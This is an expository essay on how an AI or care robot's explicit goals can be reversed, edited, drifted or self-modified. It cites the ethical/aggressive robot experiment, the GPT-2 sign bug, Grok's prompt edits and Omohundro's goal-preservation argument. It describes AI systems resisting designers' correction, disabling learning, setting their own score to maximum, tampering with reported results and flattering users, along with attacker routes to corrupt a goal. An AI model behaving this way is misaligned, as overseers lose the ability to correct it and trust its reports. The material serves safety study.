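`q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))`

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button, and e is a constant of about 2.718. As d increases, q rises along an S-shaped curve. It starts at 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08, at the wrong button, where d is 0. It reaches 0.5 at a quarter of a metre and flattens out just below 1. At one metre, q is 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), which is above 0.99.

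The program calculated q once for the human's final position and once for the robot's own. A single line then determined which value counted:

- ethical robot: `q = q(human)`
- competitive robot: `q = q(robot)`
- aggressive robot: `q = −q(human)`

Suppose, for illustration, that the buttons are one metre apart and the human is walking towards the correct one. If the robot does nothing, she arrives there and her q is above 0.99. If the robot points to the wrong button, she turns round and her q is about 0.08. The ethical robot therefore leaves her alone. With the minus sign, doing nothing scores about −0.99 and misdirecting her scores about −0.08, which is higher, so the aggressive robot points to the wrong button. The gap between the two options is still about 0.92, so the aggressive robot is as decisive as the ethical one.

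The robots behaved as the formula predicts:

| Robot | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and she changes course |
| Competitive | Walks to the correct button and blocks her | Walks to the correct button and ignores her |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and she changes course | Does nothing |

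The ethical and aggressive robots each stood still in one situation and pointed in the other. An onlooker who didn't know which button was correct could not have told them apart. Care home staff are often in that position, because they can see a robot talking to a resident without knowing whether its advice is good.

In a 2014 radio interview, Winfield agreed that anyone who could build an ethical robot could build an unethical one. In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2016) said he hadn't realised then quite how easy the change would be. Almost all of the code stayed the same, including the part that predicts the consequences of an action.

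The experiment was a demonstration on a toy task, with two buttons and a robot that always had the right answer. The paper shows three runs for each of the six situations, 18 in all. The "human" was a machine that always followed Walter's pointing, whereas a real person might stop trusting Walter after losing once. Vanderelst and Winfield altered their own program, so the experiment shows that a small change can be enough, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to gain access to that line of code. They called the result "hardly surprising" and noted that the single value was a feature of their implementation. A design in which several separate parts had to agree might be harder to redirect.

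"Ethical" also has a narrow meaning here. The formula measures how far the human is from the wrong button, not whether they reach the right one, so a human left in a far corner would score as well as one who had won.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

A similar reversal had happened by accident in a learned system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like any continuation. They then trained the language model to produce text that scored well.

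A model that pursues only the score tends to drift into nonsense that happens to score highly. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

`R = r − β × log(π / ρ)`

The reward model gives a continuation the score r. The language model in training gives that continuation the probability π, and the original model gives it the probability ρ. The penalty grows as the new model gives more probability to text that the original would rarely produce, and β sets the penalty's strength. The score shapes the tone, while the penalty keeps the text readable.

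A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, presumably because reversing the whole formula also removes the penalty for abandoning ordinary language and rewards the model for doing so. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which restored it to its proper direction. In effect, the training maximised `−r − β × log(π / ρ)`, and the model learned to write fluent English text that people would like least.

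The instructions told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent, a result that Ziegler and colleagues described as "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the program ran and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

One reversal alone would probably have disabled the model, but the two together redirected it. The raters' instructions were correct throughout, and anyone who checked them for the cause would have found a sensible rule against explicit text. With the sign reversed, the model was trained to produce the text that the rule was meant to discourage.

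GPT-2 had no goal store, so this isn't direct evidence about symbolic goals, but it does show that a learned system can also depend on a line of ordinary code, at least during training. The two kinds of system differ in how quickly a change takes effect and how easily someone can undo it. The flipped sign at OpenAI affected the model only through further training, and correcting the code afterwards would not have repaired the model already trained. In the care robot, a new minus sign would affect the next decision. Deleting it would restore the old behaviour, but would not undo what the robot had done to Ann in the meantime.

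### Why a model of what helps people also serves to harm them

To choose well for Ann, the robot has to predict how each possible action would affect her and rank the actions from most helpful to most harmful, so it also identifies the action that would hurt her most. If it knows that Ann is lonely, worries about being a burden and believes what it tells her, it can use the same knowledge to cheer her up or to make the cruel remark about her daughter.

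Vanderelst and Winfield argue that hurting someone effectively takes knowledge of their weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions, and that an ethical robot will need a basic understanding of all of these to help people. Walter, for example, can mislead the woman at the shell game because he knows that she usually follows his suggestions. Somebody could also program a simple floor-cleaning robot to hurt people, but they would have to work out what would hurt each person and then teach the robot to do it.

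*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) considers an extreme case, in which designers write down a function V that captures everything people value and give it to an extremely capable machine to maximise. A machine that maximises −V has almost the same design, and Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray flipping the sign in the computer's memory. He thought that most faulty goals would lead such a machine to kill everyone as a side effect, but that the reversed V would direct it to whatever people regard as worse than death. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the machine could also use V to find the most effective threat, which would be the outcome it ranked lowest. He therefore thought that early systems should not contain a complete description of human values.

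This is a thought experiment about a machine nobody has built. Yudkowsky points out that a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34. Nobody worries about this, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. He reserves special caution for outcomes worse than death, where even a tiny probability seems too high.

How much harm a reversal can do also depends on what the robot can do and what its model contains. A robot that can only talk, fetch things and call a nurse can't carry out most of the terrible plans its model might rank. The model may also be less reliable about harm than about help, because its makers will have collected far more evidence about ordinary kindness than about cruelty. A model that records only whether Ann is distressed is much less useful to a malicious planner than one that represents each of her fears, but it also makes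 the robot worse at comforting her.

People can also use what they know about someone to help or harm them, and the nurse who knows Ann best could probably hurt her most. But nobody can turn the nurse against Ann by changing one character of text, because the nurse's kindness also depends on her habits, her memories and colleagues who would object.

### Where the care robot's goal can change

The care robot's goal was to offer every distressed person help with whatever is distressing them:

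`want(for every x and φ: if person(x) and distressed(x, φ), then offersHelp(robot, x, φ))`

If the robot began to behave oddly, an engineer would naturally read this line first, but many changes could affect the robot's behaviour without altering the line.

Reversing a goal's sign can redirect it. Putting `not` in front of `offersHelp` gives the robot the goal of never offering help to anyone in distress. When Ann starts crying, it leaves the room. This is unkind, but the robot doesn't try to upset her. Reversing the simpler goal discussed earlier, that no person is distressed, is worse. If someone deletes the `not` from `not distressed(x)`, the robot's goal becomes that everyone is distressed, and the planner searches for ways to achieve it. In both cases, a careful reader can see the fault in the goal text. If the error is instead a misplaced minus sign in the evaluation function, the robot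 may hurt Ann even though its goal statement is correct.

Changing a goal's weight or priority can redirect it without changing its text. Lowering the weight w from 0.4 to 0.2 makes the robot recharge instead of comforting Ann, and the new number doesn't look wrong. A change of priority can be just as hard to spot. If someone moved Asimov's law about obeying orders above his law against injuring people, the wording of every law would stay the same, but a robot would injure people on command.

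Suppose someone changes the ban on reducing a person's awareness without consent into a penalty of 0.5. Sedating Ann scores 0 for the robot and +4 for her, so at w = 0.4 it is worth 1.6, or 1.1 after the penalty. Comforting her is worth only 1.0, so the robot sedates her, even though the wording of the consent rule hasn't changed.

Something like this happened by accident in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to lecture slides by Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards and made the model sycophantic. Rewarding what users like is reasonable in itself, but this reward counted for too much. The model's benchmark scores looked good, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

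An editor could redirect the goal by changing the definition of "distress". Suppose the new definition counts a person as distressed only after they report the problem to staff. The robot would then walk past Ann as she cries, because she hasn't told anyone. The goal text would still look correct, and the new definition might even pass for a sensible way to avoid false alarms. Changing the definition of `offersHelp` could also redirect the goal. If it included showing someone a paid service, the robot would become very good at finding lonely residents and selling things to them, though its goal would still sound kind.

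Changing the definition of "person" could redirect the goal without changing the wording of the goal or the rules. If the knowledge base counts only residents whose fees are up to date as persons, and Ann is behind with hers, the robot ignores her because it no longer has a reason to help her. The rule against sedation without consent also stops protecting her, because it begins with `if person(x)`.

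**The facts.** *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave et al., 2019) points out that even the best reasoner can reach false conclusions from false premises. Suppose somebody falsely enters in Ann's record that she prefers to be alone when she is upset. The robot sees her crying and shuts the door to give her privacy, even though its goal text, definitions and weights are all correct. Whoever made the entry didn't need access to the software, because a care home has good reasons to let relatives and staff record residents' preferences. A signature on the program wouldn't reveal the false entry, since the facts are supposed to change.

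**The inference rules.** The robot might use a rule that company usually helps people in distress. If someone replaces it with a rule that people calm down sooner by themselves, the robot will leave Ann and every other upset resident alone. It still aims to help, and its goal text looks correct, but its predictions are wrong. If the robot learns from results, it may detect that Ann gets worse when it leaves her and lower its confidence in the rule, whereas a robot with a reversed sign would count her getting worse as a success.

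Changing the rule that turns a plan into a command can redirect the robot. Deleting the rule would only disable the goal, because the care robot would work out that it should sit with Ann and then stay where it was. The shell game program had the ethical robot carry out the action with the highest q. Having it carry out the action with the lowest q would have made it aggressive, with no change to the formula. After the same change in the care robot, the goal text and every score in the log would still look correct. An inspector would have to compare the scores with the robot's choices to see that it kept choosing the plan with the worst score.

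Adding a name to the list of people allowed to make edits has no immediate effect. The robot still comforts Ann, its goal text is still correct, and it passes every test of its behaviour. But the new editor can later make any of the other changes, and the system will record each one as authorised, so an audit that looked only for unauthorised edits would miss them. If the robot also treats its programmers' statements as evidence about what its goal should be, the new editor might be able to mislead it just by talking to it, without editing anything.

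### Who might make these changes?

The manufacturer is in the best position to redirect a robot, because it writes and signs the software. Vanderelst and Winfield compare the risk with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company cheated on emissions tests with diesel cars that polluted far more on the road. A care robot could likewise behave properly during inspections and steer residents towards paid extras the rest of the time. A valid signature would not reveal this, because it shows only that the software came from the manufacturer.

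Vanderelst and Winfield also worry about robots with adjustable ethics settings, which a user or support engineer could set wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. The person needn't be malicious. A manager who is tired of finding robots with flat batteries might turn w down a little each month without ever deciding that the robots should stop comforting people.

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed an employee for a change to the written instructions that its chatbot, Grok, receives. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and television. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got such an answer when she sent it a photograph from a dog show. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", made at 3:15 one morning, and said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change had bypassed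 its existing review process. In February of that year, an earlier change had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. xAI said the employee responsible hadn't asked anyone for confirmation.

Grok is a trained network, and instructions of this kind are only a borderline case of an explicit goal. The details of the incident also come mainly from the company, which had an interest in blaming an individual. Still, the case shows that somebody can alter a readable instruction in a system with a very large audience even when company rules require review. People noticed within about a day because the edit was clumsy. Golbeck suspected that the answer appeared far more often than the person who made the edit intended. If Grok had raised the subject only when asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer.

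Vanderelst and Winfield consider an outside attacker the most serious danger, because identical machines can fail together. They imagine somebody hacking the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turning the cars into weapons. A change to a shared goal store could reach every home that uses the same robot, whereas a cruel carer can harm the residents of one home. Cave and colleagues point out that small accidental mistakes, if systematic, can also add up to very serious harm when a manufacturer sells the same system around the world.

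In 2016, Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed these risks. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) was no longer sure, and seriously doubted whether safety-critical machines such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions. His main reason was that explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a small number of rules, which he and Vanderelst thought made the robot "uniquely vulnerable" to attack. Someone who hacks a robot without such rules still has to work out how to turn it into a weapon.

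Calling explicit goals uniquely vulnerable seems too strong. As Cave et al. note, machines without ethical reasoning are also open to errors and corruption, and adding it might make some of them more resilient. A reversed sign redirected GPT-2, and a few lines of text redirected Grok, though neither stored its goals as explicit symbols. A driverless car with no stated ethics still relies on facts, on software that turns decisions into movement, and on a list of people who can change both.

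But Winfield is right that an explicit goal makes an attacker's job easier in some ways. The statement that lets an inspector see what the robot is for also lets an intruder see what to change, and the effect is much easier to predict than that of altering a few weights in a neural network. Cave and colleagues also warn that a corrupted machine that can explain its choices could use that ability to justify harm convincingly. If Ann's daughter asked why the robot had left her mother crying behind a closed door, it could truthfully answer that it was following the preference in her record.

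## Would the system itself change the goal?

The care robot's managers, makers and attackers could all edit its goal. A robot that could write software could also edit its own goal, and might lower the weight on Ann's good. According to the best-known argument on the subject, a capable system would usually avoid changing its own goal and would also try to stop people from changing it.

### Why a system might defend its goal

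In *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at a conference in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have a tendency to preserve their present goal "unless explicitly counteracted". He called this and other such tendencies "drives".

A planner ranks possible futures by how well they serve its present goal. Changing that goal is also an action, and it would make the system pursue something else from then on. Judged by the present goal, that future is usually worse. The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them, either through a mutation or because a malicious arsonist suggests it. If the agent foresees that it would then burn its library, it has a reason to reject the suggestion. The care robot can likewise predict that a version of itself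 with no concern for Ann would leave her crying. It ranks that future low because of what happens to Ann, so it doesn't need a separate goal of preserving its goals.

Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but later versions of the system can serve that goal only if they can identify it. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to write their goals out clearly and protect them from change. If he is right, a system that began with goals spread through a network might give itself an explicit goal, which an intruder could then change by editing a single statement.

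All this assumes the system has consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would remove such inconsistencies, because they waste resources and let others exploit it. Until then, it may have no settled standard for judging whether to change its goal.

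He also described three odd cases in which a system would change its goal on purpose. First, the goal might refer to itself. A system whose goal is to have the number zero stored where the goal is now would have to overwrite the goal. Second, a system short of memory might delete parts of a long goal that it doesn't expect to need. Third, a system might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and then show others the change to deter them. Only the third case seems likely to matter in practice, because a desire to retaliate could help a system with almost any goal.

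### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds only for some designs. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the evaluation function it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do.

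The agent values a course of action by adding up the scores of future steps, with later steps counting for less:

`value = u₁ + γ × u₂ + γ² × u₃ + ...`

Here u₁ is the score of the next step, u₂ is the score of the step after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent uses the expected value of this sum because outcomes are uncertain. How it treats self-modification depends on which evaluation function supplies the scores and on whether the agent predicts that a modification will change its later behaviour.

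Suppose the care robot gives a day a score of 0.8 if it comforts Ann and 0.1 if it ignores her. It could replace this evaluation function with one that gives every day a score of 1. It would then have no reason to comfort her, and suppose that it would in fact ignore her. Over the next ten days, leaving out the discount γ, the totals are:

| Way of valuing | Function that scores the future | Behaviour the robot predicts after the change | Keep the function | Replace it |
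|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Comforts Ann as before | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | Ignores Ann | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot replaces the function because it will be pleased with every day afterwards. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that plays by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its own score permanently to 1, so it no longer needs to play chess. They prove that giving every outcome the maximum score is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, such an agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, and it might be hard for people to stop.

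The ignorant robot has no preference, because it assumes that it will go on comforting Ann however it changes itself. It might delete its concern for her by accident, perhaps while freeing memory.

The realistic robot keeps its evaluation function because it foresees that Ann will suffer and still counts that as bad. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts out choosing the best actions by this realistic standard, all its later versions will choose actions that are equally good by the original evaluation function.

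The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers turning itself into a version that would act worse after at least one possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so the switch would lower its expected value, and an agent that chooses optimally won't make it. The same reasoning applies to every later version. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

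This result supports Omohundro's argument but adds two conditions. A system protects its goal only if it can predict what a modification will do and judges the result by its current evaluation function. Designers can build systems that fail to meet either condition, and Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build such systems.

### What the theorem assumes

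The theorem assumes an agent that makes no mistakes in choosing and knows what each modification would do to it. Everitt and colleagues named the second assumption as the next one to relax. A real robot might install an update that seems to improve its speech recognition but also stops it from hearing quiet crying. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, called the gradual version of this "goal drift", in which a system revises its code and unintended side effects change its goals. This can happen even if the system wants to keep its original goals.

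The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, not the manager turning down a weight, and it doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the information it scores. A realistic chess program wouldn't set its score to 1, but it might alter the chessboard program to make it report wins. Omohundro similarly pointed out that a program whose goal is to increase the number in its win counter can edit the counter. Making the goal about games actually won removes that incentive, as long as the program can tell a won game from a false report.

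Even when the theorem applies fully, the system protects bad goals as well as good ones. A robot that plans to sedate residents so that nobody is distressed has a reason to stop its designers from correcting that goal. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the main risk of realistic agents.

A realistic agent may also resist learning. If each lesson changes its evaluation function, future versions of the agent will score worse by its present function, so it will do better by that function if it switches the learning off. Yudkowsky's proposal to treat the stated goal as evidence can avoid this, because lessons then change the agent's beliefs about its target rather than the target itself.

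### Could a system see through its own motives?

Nine years before he criticised the dopamine drip scenario, Loosemore (2005) argued in a post to the SL4 mailing list, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, that a system that understood its motives well enough could overrule them. He pictured an AI as an intelligence with a set of motivation modules underneath. The AI could read its own blueprint to find out which module caused which desire, then switch modules on or off.

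He used his own anger as an example. Under stress he sometimes shouted at his son, regretted it, and wished he could switch the anger off for good. He said this wish came from "pure self-knowledge", not from a new motive.

Loosemore then imagined an AI with curiosity as its only motive. It wonders what other pleasures would be like and realises that it can choose any of them. Some choices, such as a passion for making paperclips, could eventually lead it to destroy all sentient life. Choosing compassion would avoid that risk but limit its later experiments. Loosemore expected the AI to choose compassion, though he wasn't certain. He wrote that with "no criteria either way", it would lean slightly in that direction.

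Brian Atkins, another participant, had already objected that understanding a desire doesn't create a wish to change it. If an AI wanted only paperclips, he asked, where in its software would the decision to override that goal happen? "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants", he wrote.

Loosemore's examples tend to support Atkins. Loosemore presumably regretted shouting because he loved his son. A man who enjoyed frightening his son could understand his anger just as well and decide to keep it. The AI in the other example explores new pleasures because it is curious, but curiosity alone doesn't explain why it would prefer a future with sentient life. If it prefers compassion, something in its design must produce that preference.

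Loosemore has a point about systems with several separate motives, because one motive can give the system a reason to remove another. For example, a companion robot built to Mikeda and Goertzel's design might switch off its need for affiliation for Ann's sake, because that need was making her too dependent on the robot. It might also weaken its need to nurture her because her other friends made it feel less needed. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues doesn't settle which would happen, since it assumes a single evaluation function.

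### Why fixing one kind of change worsens another

Learning alone can also change a system's goals. In the 2018 book chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues describe four ways a system's effective goals might change and argue that the remedies interfere with one another.

Motivation drift is a change in what the system values. People learn to like mushrooms, or come to value money for its own sake. Herd and colleagues explain this by association, in which something that reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself. For example, residents often thank the care robot after it comforts them. If the robot comes to value thanks, it may spend its afternoons with a cheerful resident who thanks it constantly, and leave Ann alone.

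One remedy is to hard-wire the goal and prevent the robot from coming to value anything else. The robot would then treat thanks only as a sign that it may have helped, and would work out each time what its action did for the resident.

But representation drift, the diamond machine's problem, is more dangerous when goals are hard-wired. In a mild case, someone decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection. Herd and colleagues also imagine an agent that at first makes people happy in conventional ways, then learns more about the world and concludes that forcing heroin on them would work better.

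Association can protect people from this sort of upheaval. Herd and colleagues use the example of a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. He began helping as a way of following God's word, but over the years helping gained a value of its own. A care robot that had come to value sitting with lonely people might likewise keep visiting Ben even after redefining `distressed` in terms of stress hormones. A robot that visited him only because of the hard-wired goal would stop as soon as he no longer met the definition.

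The remaining kinds of change are deliberate. In motivation hacking, a system edits its own motives to make them easier to satisfy. Herd and colleagues compare this to being offered an implant that would make every moment of a person's life ecstatic, without the usual harm from drugs. Someone who adds up future pleasure would accept, while someone who asks what would happen to their present projects would refuse. Hedonistic and realistic agents differ in the same way, and the same remedy applies. The system should predict what an action will do in the world and score the result by its present motives.

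Herd and colleagues aren't fully convinced by this remedy. People who have enjoyed new pleasures may come to value new pleasures in general, and their present motives would then give them a reason to get the implant. A system that learns values by association could do the same.

The remedy, predicting outcomes in detail, also takes far more computing than relying on learned associations, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. A machine that had to simulate the world before pursuing each line of thought might be too slow to be useful. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which associations guide the system's thoughts, but the system must fully predict the outcome of any action before taking it, including an edit to its own motives.

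In representation hacking, the system keeps its motives but changes its picture of the world until they seem satisfied. An agent that values fluffy rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones. The care robot could play itself a recording of Ann laughing. To prevent this, the designer must define the goal so that a simulation can't satisfy it. This is harder if the system spreads value by association, because a good simulation resembles the real thing and is likely to acquire value too.

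The designer therefore faces a dilemma. A human-like system that learns values by association copes better when its concepts change, but its motives can drift and it is more prone to both kinds of hacking. A system with hard-wired goals avoids motivation drift and is less prone to hacking, but a change in its concepts could be catastrophic.

Herd and colleagues leaned towards the human-like design, partly because they expected it to be easier to build. They also thought that most people, given almost unlimited power, would probably use it to make others much better off. That is a doubtful basis for a design, since many rulers with far less power have done the opposite. Their chapter reports no experiments, and they say it doesn't allow a firm conclusion. The trade-off seems most serious for a machine that keeps revising its concepts. A simple robot with a frozen classifier could have a hard-wired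 goal with less risk of drift, but it would learn less about the people in its care.

### Emotions that the system cannot edit

Some designs try to combine the advantages of both approaches. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, proposed giving a machine human-like moral emotions that it can't modify. He observed that people are prone to greed and addiction, but are usually saved by feelings such as guilt and shame, which they can't simply switch off. In a machine, such emotions could overrule clever arguments for a harmful act.

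Waser cites Eurisko as evidence of what happens without fixed parts. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, wrote its own rules of thumb and gave each one a score. One new rule soon had a score of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat eventually found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have altered any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat added a small protected layer that they couldn't change. He also found a rule under which all machine-made rules were terrible and should be removed. That rule was one of the first that Eurisko removed, which solved the problem. Eurisko's self-crediting rule shows that a real system can corrupt its own evaluation without any wish to feel good. The program favoured rules with high scores, and this rule got a high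 score by crediting itself.

Waser argued partly against Yudkowsky, who thought in 2001 that sealing off a goal system would not work in the long term. Yudkowsky relied instead on a single top-level goal, Friendliness, which the machine would want to keep. Waser replied that this works only if the goal contains no contradictions and nobody can replace it, by accident or on purpose.

Fixed emotions also have weaknesses. Omohundro considered a machine that felt revulsion at the thought of changing its own code. He expected it to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the work that revolted it. Guilt about harming people might be harder to get around, because the robot could feel guilty even about harm it caused through another machine. But it would have to recognise that it had caused harm, so representation drift could prevent the guilt. If the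 robot gradually came to treat a resident's silence as consent, it would sedate her without feeling guilty.

The designer also has to choose which morality to make permanent. Waser's morality would require machines to regulate their selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. It would give human needs no priority over those of intelligent machines, though many relatives of care home residents would want a robot that puts human needs first.

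### Giving the system a goal about its goals

Goertzel has proposed several ways for a system to improve itself without losing its aims. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes one, a framework that a designer could wrap around many different AI systems. It includes a powerful but narrow AI that estimates probabilities. Goertzel offers "an informal but careful argument" that the whole system might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. Such a system can't be more reliable than its predictions. If it wrongly estimated that a care robot would still comfort Ann after an upgrade, it could approve the upgrade to serve that goal, and the upgrade would destroy the goal.

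Ten years later, Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, was sceptical about making parts of a system unchangeable. He expected the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, or the system to persuade or bribe someone into changing them. He preferred to give the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. The simplest one says that each change must be smaller than the last:

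`d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))`

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. N is a fixed interval, and c is a number below 1. If the goals changed by 1 unit during the last interval and c is 0.5, they must change by less than 0.5 in the next, then by less than 0.25, and so on. The goals settle down because the later changes add up to less than 1 unit.

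However, the goals may still settle far from where they started. If c is 0.9, the later changes can add up to almost 9 units, because the metagoal compares each set of goals with the previous set, not the original.

This also creates a problem after tampering. Suppose an intruder shifts the robot's goals by 10 units and c is 0.4. If the robot follows the metagoal literally, it can move back by less than 4 units in the next interval, less than 1.6 in the one after, and less than 6.67 in total, which is about two-thirds of the original shift. Its makers could still restore the old goals from a copy, but the metagoal would not help them.

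Goertzel argues that, under favourable conditions, a system with this metagoal will approach a single stable pattern of behaviour from any starting point, apart from small random fluctuations. He draws on the contraction mapping theorem, under which repeatedly applying a rule that always brings any two points closer by at least a fixed proportion leads every point to the same place. But the metagoal only shrinks the successive changes within one system, so two robots could both obey it and settle permanently on different goals, such as being kind and being cruel.

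He calls the treatment semi-formal and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence, random events might change the goals faster than it can stabilize them, or later modifications might bypass it. The difference measure d could also be misleading, which is a serious worry for explicit goals. Deleting the `not` from `not distressed(x)` changes a single symbol, so a measure that counted symbols would rate a complete reversal as a tiny change.

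Other versions of the metagoal let the metagoal itself, and even the measure d, change by smaller and smaller amounts. Goertzel also describes "moderated goal evolution", in which the system aims for a target amount of change instead of none. That might suit a machine whose original goals no longer fit its circumstances. But even slow changes can eventually produce a goal that the machine's makers would have rejected.

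### What a stability condition guarantees

MetaMo, a framework from 2025, applies a similar idea to a system's goals and moods together. According to Mikeda and Goertzel, who use it in their design for conversational agents, it represents the agent's motivation as a joint state:

`X = G × M`

G holds the goals, and M holds the modulators, settings such as arousal and focus that affect how the agent pursues those goals. At each update, the agent appraises its situation, then decides what to do. Two "overgoals" influence the process. Individuation favours safety and continuity, while transcendence favours exploration and growth.

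If F is the whole update, and x and y are any two joint states the agent might be in, MetaMo requires that:

`d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε`, with c below 1

After each update, the distance between the two states must be at most c times what it was before, plus a small allowance ε. If c is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, two states that start 10 units apart are at most 8.1 apart after one update, and in the long run no more than about 0.5 apart. Mikeda and Goertzel say this prevents a small disturbance from growing into a large change in behaviour. The project's note, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, points to code and documentation and says the framework is meant to ensure ethical alignment as well as stability.

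A one-line example satisfies the condition exactly, with c = 0.8 and no need for an allowance:

`x′ = 0.8x + 0.2g`

Let x be the robot's current level of concern for Ann, x′ its level after the next update, and g the level its designers intended. If g and x are both 10, x′ is also 10. If x drops to 0 after a bad day, the next three updates raise it to 2, 3.6 and 4.88. After 20 updates it has recovered to 9.88 without anyone's help.

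This works because g is fixed in the rule and isn't part of the state that the rule updates. In MetaMo the goals are part of the state, so the condition also applies to two copies of a robot whose goals differ. If the update left the goals unchanged, the copies would stay as far apart as they began, which the condition allows only if the difference is small. To satisfy the condition, the update has to move different goals towards roughly the same place, and the update rule must determine where that is.

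Suppose someone changes g to −10. The robot's concern for Ann falls from 10 to 6, then to 2.8, then to 0.24, and turns negative at the next update. After 20 updates it is −9.77, and the robot is almost as firmly set on hurting her as it was on helping her. The stability condition still holds, because c is still 0.8 and g does not affect how fast two states approach each other. If a nurse noticed the change and reset x to 10 without correcting g, the robot's concern would drop to 6 at the next update and keep falling.

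## How far can the architecture protect the goal?

A designer can make anything in the goal store, including the number g in the stability rule, hard to change. Engineers already protect the software in phones, cars and bank cards against changes, and most of their methods would work for a goal, though each method stops only some changes.

### Read-only storage

The simplest protection is to store the goal where the robot can't overwrite it while running. In the weak version, the operating system marks the goal file as read-only for the planner, but anyone with an administrator's password can remove the mark. In the strong version, the manufacturer writes the goal into a chip whose contents no software can alter, so an intruder has to open the robot and replace the chip.

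Storing the goal on a read-only chip prevents accidental edits and most attacks over a network. But the planner usually copies the goal into ordinary memory at start-up and works from the copy. If a fault or an intruder changes the copy, the robot pursues the altered goal until it restarts, even though the chip still holds the correct text. The planner can reread the chip before each decision, but this protects only the goal text, not the evaluation function or the definitions.

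### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 binary digits, and changing one character of the file changes about half of them. Deleting the `not` from `not distressed(x)` therefore produces a very different hash, even though the edit removes only one symbol. The robot can store the hash of the approved file and compare it every morning with the hash of the current file. However, an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the stored hash too.

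A digital signature deals with this by using two matching keys. The manufacturer keeps a private key that makes signatures, and the robot holds a public key that can only check them. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key could be the pair 3 and 33, the private key 7, and the hash of the goal file 4.

1. The manufacturer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
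2. The robot raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so it accepts the file.
3. If somebody edits the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, and the robot rejects the file.

To sign the edited file, the intruder needs the 7. Anyone can work it out here, because 33 is 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits that nobody can factor with today's computers.

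An intruder may find it easier to steal the private key, and Winfield doubted that such measures would deter attackers willing to do so. He also suggested encrypting the ethical rules. Without the key, intruders couldn't see what to change, but inspectors couldn't read the rules either, and inspection was a main reason for writing the goal down.

An intruder could also put back an old goal file whose signature is still valid. Suppose last year's file allowed sedation, and the manufacturer signed it before anyone noticed. To keep that file out, the robot needs a version counter that only goes up, and it has to reject any file with a lower number.

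### A signed goal with an unsigned definition

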